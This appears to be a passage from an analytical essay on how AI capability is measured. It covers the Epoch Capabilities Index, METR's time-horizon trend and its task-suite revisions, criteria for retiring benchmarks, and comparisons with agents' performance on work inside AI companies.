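| 88% to 95% | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If these gains came from four successive years, the first curve would show steady progress, while the second would show progress slowing by more than half. We can't tell from these scores which curve is right, because both can fit them perfectly.

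The choice of curve distorts the scale less when many benchmarks overlap. As models near the top score on one benchmark, a harder one replaces it and the distortion starts again from the bottom of the new curve. Over a decade, the periods when progress looks too fast or too slow roughly cancel out. This still requires all the curves to have the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

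Even after the curve is settled, the quantity on the vertical axis is still a choice. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which plots as a straight line. According to the line they fitted to time horizons, the same gain multiplies a model's time horizon by about 7.6 every year, which plots as an exponential curve. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on which quantity is plotted.

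Time horizons are measured in hours of human work, a unit that has meaning outside the statistical model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that the ECI lacks such a unit and is harder to interpret, but can combine many more benchmarks. Hours are not necessarily a better unit of ability, however, because a task that takes a person ten times as long need not require ten times the skill.

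Conclusions about direction are safer than conclusions about size. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, repeated parts of its analysis with Chatbot Arena ratings and with an index from Artificial Analysis in place of the ECI. Two of its results kept the same sign on all three scales. To say whether one year's progress was twice another's, we also have to trust the distances on the scale.

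### One number for several skills

The ECI assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found cases where this assumption fails. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models tended to score higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower.

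Greg Burnham of Epoch AI studied nearly the same data with principal components analysis, which looks for the few patterns behind most of the variation in a set of scores. Ho and colleagues report that two patterns explained most of it. The first roughly matched the general capability that the ECI measures. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models.

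When benchmarks test more than one skill, the change-of-mix problem from the start of this section also applies to whole benchmarks. Suppose a model has a capability of 3 in coding and 1 in vision, and an index gives every benchmark equal weight. The model gets about 2 if half the benchmarks test coding and half test vision, but about 2.4 if 70% test coding. Ho and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness. Splitting one benchmark into two halves would roughly double its influence, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

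The choice of benchmarks matters more when models score close together. In the paper, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were about one unit apart, too far for a modest change in the set of benchmarks to reverse their order. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, so their order could easily depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI had included.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity. If a model scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. Because Epoch AI scales these indices to the same level as the general one, they show which models specialise but not whether AI as a whole is better at mathematics than at programming.

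### The apparent acceleration of 2024

Benchmark makers write new tests with current models in mind, so they have little reason to include tasks that every model already passes. They also tend to test the skills that developers are working on. If developers and new benchmarks both concentrate on mathematics and coding, an index built from those benchmarks can start rising faster even though average progress across all skills has not sped up.

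This could affect one of the index's most striking results. When Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the record-setting models, the lines met in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterwards. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold for an acceleration.

Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test how far such a result can be trusted. When the rate of progress doubled, their method usually detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. When progress was steady, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. If one in five periods contained a real acceleration and the method detected every one, only about 40% of the accelerations it reported would be real. They therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further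 investigation, not as proof.

METR found that the doubling time for time horizons may have shortened from seven months to four in 2024, which is 1.75 times as fast, but this may not be independent evidence that progress sped up. Both measures rely on the same kind of S-shaped curve and join easier tests to harder ones, so they could agree because they share a fault. In the example with models X, Y and Z, halving the new benchmark's slope doubled Z's lead. If the fitted curve is too shallow for the harder tests, either measure will overstate the gains on them, and progress will seem to speed up when the best models reach those tests.

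In 2026 Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in other data. It found one in time horizons and in an index built only from mathematics benchmarks, but not in WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. The mathematics result is evidence that a shift between subjects isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shift towards harder mathematics tests with steeper slopes. WeirdML is a single test, so its trend doesn't depend on joining old and new benchmarks. If the joins had caused the acceleration elsewhere, we would expect WeirdML not to show one. However, WeirdML covers few skills and may be too noisy to show a change of pace.

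The evidence is therefore stronger for faster progress in mathematics and software than for a general acceleration. A more decisive test would be to run models from before and after the break on two sets of benchmarks, one published before 2024 and one after, and fit a separate index to each set. If progress sped up on both, the change in benchmarks could not be the main cause. The older set would need enough hard tasks to distinguish between the newer models.

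### When to retire a benchmark

Linking can extend a trend line only if some sound items or comparable results connect the two tests. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, propose seven grounds for retiring a benchmark. They include saturation, contamination and a high rate of wrong labels. In MMLU, for example, one study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed. The other four grounds are:

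- **Statistical bias.** An unbalanced test rewards the wrong behaviour. A model can do well on a test of spotting rare faults, for example, by never reporting one.
- **An obsolete task.** Systems have effectively solved the task, or it no longer matters. Unscrambling words may be an obsolete task for testing reasoning models.
- **Outdated assumptions.** The test simplifies real use in a way that no longer fits, such as asking a model to find one fact in a long text when users need it to combine several.
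- **Changed meanings.** People have come to understand the task or its labels differently.

Some of these faults call for only partial retirement. The makers can remove leaked items, rebalance the answers or correct a few labels, then publish the revised benchmark under a new version number. An obsolete task or an outdated assumption usually means retiring the whole benchmark. In either case, San Joaquin and colleagues want a public report that gives the reasons, suggests a replacement if there is one and explains how to interpret past scores.

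The list deliberately has no numerical thresholds, so two panels could apply it to the same benchmark and disagree. The paper also points out that AI companies have little reason to retire tests that make their models look good. It suggests that outside bodies, such as the EU's AI Office, keep lists of retired benchmarks and let benchmark makers appeal.

A benchmark that has been partly retired and corrected is a new test, so its scores have to be linked to the old ones. This requires running several of the same models on both versions. Without those runs, the trend line has to show a break where the version changes.

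Sometimes there is no acceptable way to link an old test to a new one. NAEP's long-term trend in science continued until 1999, but its governing board left science out of the next round, in 2004, because the questions were seriously out of date and it was unclear how to write comparable new ones.

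## METR's time horizon as a trend still in use

METR published its first time-horizon trend in March 2025, and forecasters, journalists and AI companies still use it. METR has since changed the underlying task suite twice, from TH1 to TH1.1 in January 2026 and to TH2 in November 2026. It released the results of individual runs for the first two suites, so outsiders have been able to check this trend more thoroughly than most.

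### From human times to a horizon

Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. TH1.1 has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from the HCAST collection, and five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result.

To find out how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as fast as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 5. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that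 about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks with no valid timings.

Each AI model then attempts every task several times. METR fits this formula to its passes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item response formula with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. The difficulties come from timing people, whereas an ordinary item response model estimates them from the systems' own results.

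Suppose a model's fitted log-odds of success are 3.52 − 0.86 ln t, where t is the task length in minutes. The odds are even when ln t = 3.52/0.86 = 4.09, or t is about 60 minutes, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour. The same curve predicts success on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 23% of four-hour tasks and 8% of 16-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. That ratio is typical of the real models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method.

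METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. In its 2025 paper, METR found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025.

A model with a one-hour horizon is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take people an hour. The model itself usually needs less time, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in TH1. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Most of those outcomes therefore depended on something other than how long the tasks take people.

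### The revision of January 2026

For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the description or the human time of another 53. The number of tasks estimated to take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models and published the results in *Time Horizon 1.1*. Because the models had not changed, any change in their horizons had to come from the test, apart from random variation between runs.

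| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The older models' estimated horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made the trend line steeper. GPT-5's estimated horizon went from 16 times that of GPT-4 (1106) to 59 times, or from 4.0 doublings to 5.9. The doubling time for the trend since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.

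The new doubling time lies just inside the 95% confidence interval of the old one, which ran from 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance because the interval describes how much the estimate might vary with a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts 155 shared tasks and 1,707 shared runs, and notes that the two releases are therefore not independent replications.

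METR thinks the new tasks probably follow a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. That would be task-distribution drift, but the new software could also have changed the time horizons. To separate these effects, METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with both the old and new software.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
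|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

o3's horizon rose because of the new tasks, which lengthened it by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. The new software, Inspect, shortened it on the old tasks and hardly changed it on the new ones. Either change alone cut GPT-4o's horizon by about a third. When METR compared results task by task, both models also scored significantly better in Vivaria, so something in Vivaria's prompts or tools suited them.

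METR concludes that software explains a relatively small share of the changes. That fits two of these three models reasonably well, but not GPT-4o, and the comparison didn't include GPT-5 or GPT-4 (1106), whose horizons changed the most. The software may also have made the trend line slightly steeper. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 31 times GPT-4o's in Vivaria and 45 times in Inspect, a difference of half a doubling. That difference depends largely on GPT-4o's horizon, which is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction.

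### How far other choices move the horizons

In March 2026, METR published a research note on how the horizons depend on the analysis. The fitting procedure had mistakenly included a penalty on steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable analysis choices, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was the longest at the time.

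The standard curve gives a lot of weight to failures on very easy tasks, because it predicts that a strong model will almost never fail them. When one does, the fit flattens the whole curve. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been nine hours instead of twelve, even though it would have passed more tasks. Other curve shapes lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A curve with the same slope for all models best predicted results on task families left out of the fit.

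Of the 228 tasks, 34 are public, along with their solutions. Leaving these out changes most models' horizons by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The details suggest that contamination isn't the cause. Nearly all of the drop comes from the five RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem. The note's author sees the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

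The essay *How to game the METR plot* had made a related complaint about the earlier suite, which had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models. Most of these were cybersecurity competition or machine-learning engineering tasks, which AI companies were deliberately training their models to do. The essay doesn't claim that companies did this to improve their position on the chart. But if models practise the kinds of task in the suite, the horizon will grow faster than their ability at other software work, much as practice on multiple-choice questions raised MMLU scores.

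The human task times are also imprecise. METR's note estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times are too long by chance, so a model that passes them gets too much credit. According to the note, correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

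*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines an error in the other direction. METR estimates a task's length by averaging only the successful human attempts. If one person finishes a task in three hours and three others give up after five, the task counts as three hours long. Accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. METR left out the failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons, so the full correction may be too large.

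| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Remove the mistaken penalty | Recent models down by up to 20% |
| Use another curve shape | Recent models down by up to 35% |
| Use private tasks only | Most within 5–10%, Opus 4.6 down 40% |
| Cap human times at eight hours | Recent models down 10–15% |
| Correct for noise in human times | Best models down about 30%, very uncertain |
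| Count failed human attempts | Up 28–47% |

The same November 2026 reanalysis found that an error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too, which moves the trend line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date when the line reaches any given horizon by about five months.

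An error that grows with task length is a more serious problem. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger professionals for its harder tasks. If it had, they would have finished the long tasks faster, so METR would have underestimated the length of those tasks and the horizons of the newest models. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one.

### Whether ten times as long means equally harder

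The formula also assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of its human time. The authors of the October 2026 study replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

log-odds of success = α − βf(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, β is the same for every model, and f converts human time to AI difficulty. The curve f can bend but never fall. Fitted to 228 tasks and 26 models, it was close to a straight line over most of the range and nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people ten times as long is hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

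This matters most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of whose estimates moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The new curve also predicted results on left-out tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures in the study, so the flat region is probably a real feature of these tasks. The flat region doesn't undermine the general upward trend, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* does not dispute. Across the whole suite, the time a task takes humans is a good predictor of how hard it is for AI.

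The study also plotted the models' abilities, α, without converting them to hours. After rescaling, the abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons and matched them more closely than the study's own improved horizons did. So METR's line may be a better record of how ability has grown than of how many minutes of human work each model could handle.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

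By early 2026, METR's task suite was running out of hard tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, METR noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

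Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced METR's third suite on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original, and tasks that are more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

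A working week is about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. Seven months later, the horizon would be 24 hours if it doubled every seven months, 37 hours if it doubled every 131 days, and 46 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. The new figure fits the faster rates better. But Opus 4.6's horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, and the two figures come from different task suites, so we can't tell from this comparison which rate is right.

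Human times are harder to establish for such long tasks. Even in TH1.1, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. If the estimates for long tasks were double the true times while the times for short tasks were right, the newest models' measured horizons would also be doubled, and the trend would include a doubling that never happened. Over one year, this would make a true doubling time of 131 days look like 96 days. A researcher who co-wrote the original paper raised this concern about 2025 in a note for METR, crediting it to his colleague Tom Cunningham.

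Longer tasks can also bend the trend line if f changes shape beyond the range of the old suite. Another flat stretch would make horizons rise sharply with little gain in ability, and a steep one would make progress appear to stall. The October study therefore recommended publishing diagnostic plots of human time against AI difficulty alongside the horizons, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues included robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics with their results.

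The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. These are only two kinds of task, but METR had seen signs of the same weakness in June, when Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in an open-ended research task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued against the idea that transformative AI is imminent, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results.

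A program can check most of the tasks behind METR's time-horizon trend, and developers can train models on any task that a program can check. The trend could therefore keep rising at the same rate while models' judgment improves much more slowly. To find out whether this is happening, METR would have to give the same judgment tasks to several generations of models.

### Work inside AI companies

Two AI companies have published figures on how well their agents do the companies' own work. OpenAI's figures come from its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If those two kinds of task are about equally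 long, the gap in success rates is as large as the drop from making a task 17 times longer on a METR curve with a slope of 0.86. The type of work evidently matters a great deal, so a single horizon for "research at OpenAI" averages over very different abilities.

Google's figures are in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares both companies' data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and argues that the benchmarks are badly misleading. He uses horizons at 80% success throughout. He gets each model's benchmark horizon by converting its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to METR's scale. The hours and minutes below follow from his ratios.

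| Horizon at 80% success | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Real work inside the company | 12 min | 9 min |
| Benchmark estimate for the matching model | 6.6 hours (33 times) | 6.2 hours (41 times) |
| Benchmark estimate for the best model on 1 September | 26.7 hours (133 times) | 26.7 hours (177 times) |

The last row should not count against the benchmark, because it compares one company's results at work with the estimated ability of a different, stronger model. That mismatch alone accounts for a factor of about four. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer comparisons.

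Both of those benchmark estimates were converted from another index rather than measured directly by METR, but they look plausible. If the reported working week is a 50% horizon and the 80% horizon is still about five times shorter, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about eight hours, close to the 6.6 hours in the table.

Using an 80% success threshold makes the gap larger than it would be at 50%. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so their 50% horizon on that work is probably two to three hours. The benchmark horizon at 50% success is 40 hours, which is 13 to 20 times as long. One possible reason for the difference is that some tasks at work are impossible for any agent, for example because they depend on information or access it doesn't have. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum.

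Even a small share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten the 80% horizon. With a slope of 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. If 15% of tasks of every length were impossible, the 50% horizon would fall to 6.6 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to 24 minutes, because the model would have to pass 94% of the remaining tasks to reach 80% overall. If 20% were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its suite, but a record of real work includes requests that could never have succeeded.

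The two sides also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a task, and says its two-hour tasks are best understood as taking a new hire or freelance contractor two hours. A researcher who knows the company's code would usually be faster. If staff need a third of a newcomer's time, a task recorded as 12 minutes at OpenAI would count as 36 minutes on METR's scale, and the ratio would fall from 33 to 11.

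Neither adjustment is known well enough to say how much of the gap would remain, but some of it almost certainly would. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, including the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The maintainers who reviewed SWE-bench solutions rejected about half of those that had passed automated tests. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks, so a 30-fold gap between benchmark tasks and messy research would not be unusual.

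Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's line predict. Four months is a short period, and OpenAI said in its September post *Research acceleration* (2026) that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks. Such a change in the mix of tasks can hide progress. Testing each new model on the same sample of past tasks would avoid this problem.

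That September post also announced that OpenAI had met its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI could have met this goal even if agents finish fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks alone, because the definition allows for human direction and includes no success rate. Anthropic has kept most of its equivalent data secret, redacting most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

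Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't justify handing a model a week of ordinary work, and METR says the same. His figures are much weaker evidence that the trend line misstates how well models do the tasks it covers, or how fast they have improved at them.

### How much of the line will bear extrapolation

Time horizons rise steeply in every version of METR's data, by far more than the known errors in human times or curve fitting could produce. They rose at least 16-fold from GPT-4 (1106) to GPT-5. The rate of increase is less certain, and it depends more on which tasks and years are included than on the statistical method.

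| Suite and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| TH1, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| TH1, since 2023 | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| TH1.1, since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| TH1, since 2024 | 109 days | 10 times |
| TH1.1, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| TH2, as reported in November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

These estimates of the doubling time all fall between three and seven months, and those for more recent periods tend to fall in the lower half of that range. The range is precise enough to support a forecast of large gains within a year, but not to predict whether they will be fourfold or tenfold.

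Forecasts from the trend have so far been too low. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She suspected that progress had recently accelerated and predicted 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. If models have reached a horizon of a working week, they are already near that 80th percentile, though the change of task suite makes the forecast hard to score exactly.

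The uncertainty grows quickly the further ahead the trend is extended. In late 2025, the note on limitations still forecast a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. Reaching that from 40 hours takes only about two more doublings, or seven months at the latest reported rate and 14 at the original one. The note also points out that in one well-known forecasting model, a single assumption about how the growth speeds up can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on that assumption.

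The meaning of a one-month horizon is also unclear. Most month-long projects require people to work together, ask questions and change course after feedback, and METR's suite had no tasks with that kind of exchange. A model might do a month's work if a manager checked on it daily but fail if left alone. Anyone who builds tasks that include such exchanges will have to decide how much help counts as part of the job, and that decision could change the measured horizon as much as any improvement in the models.
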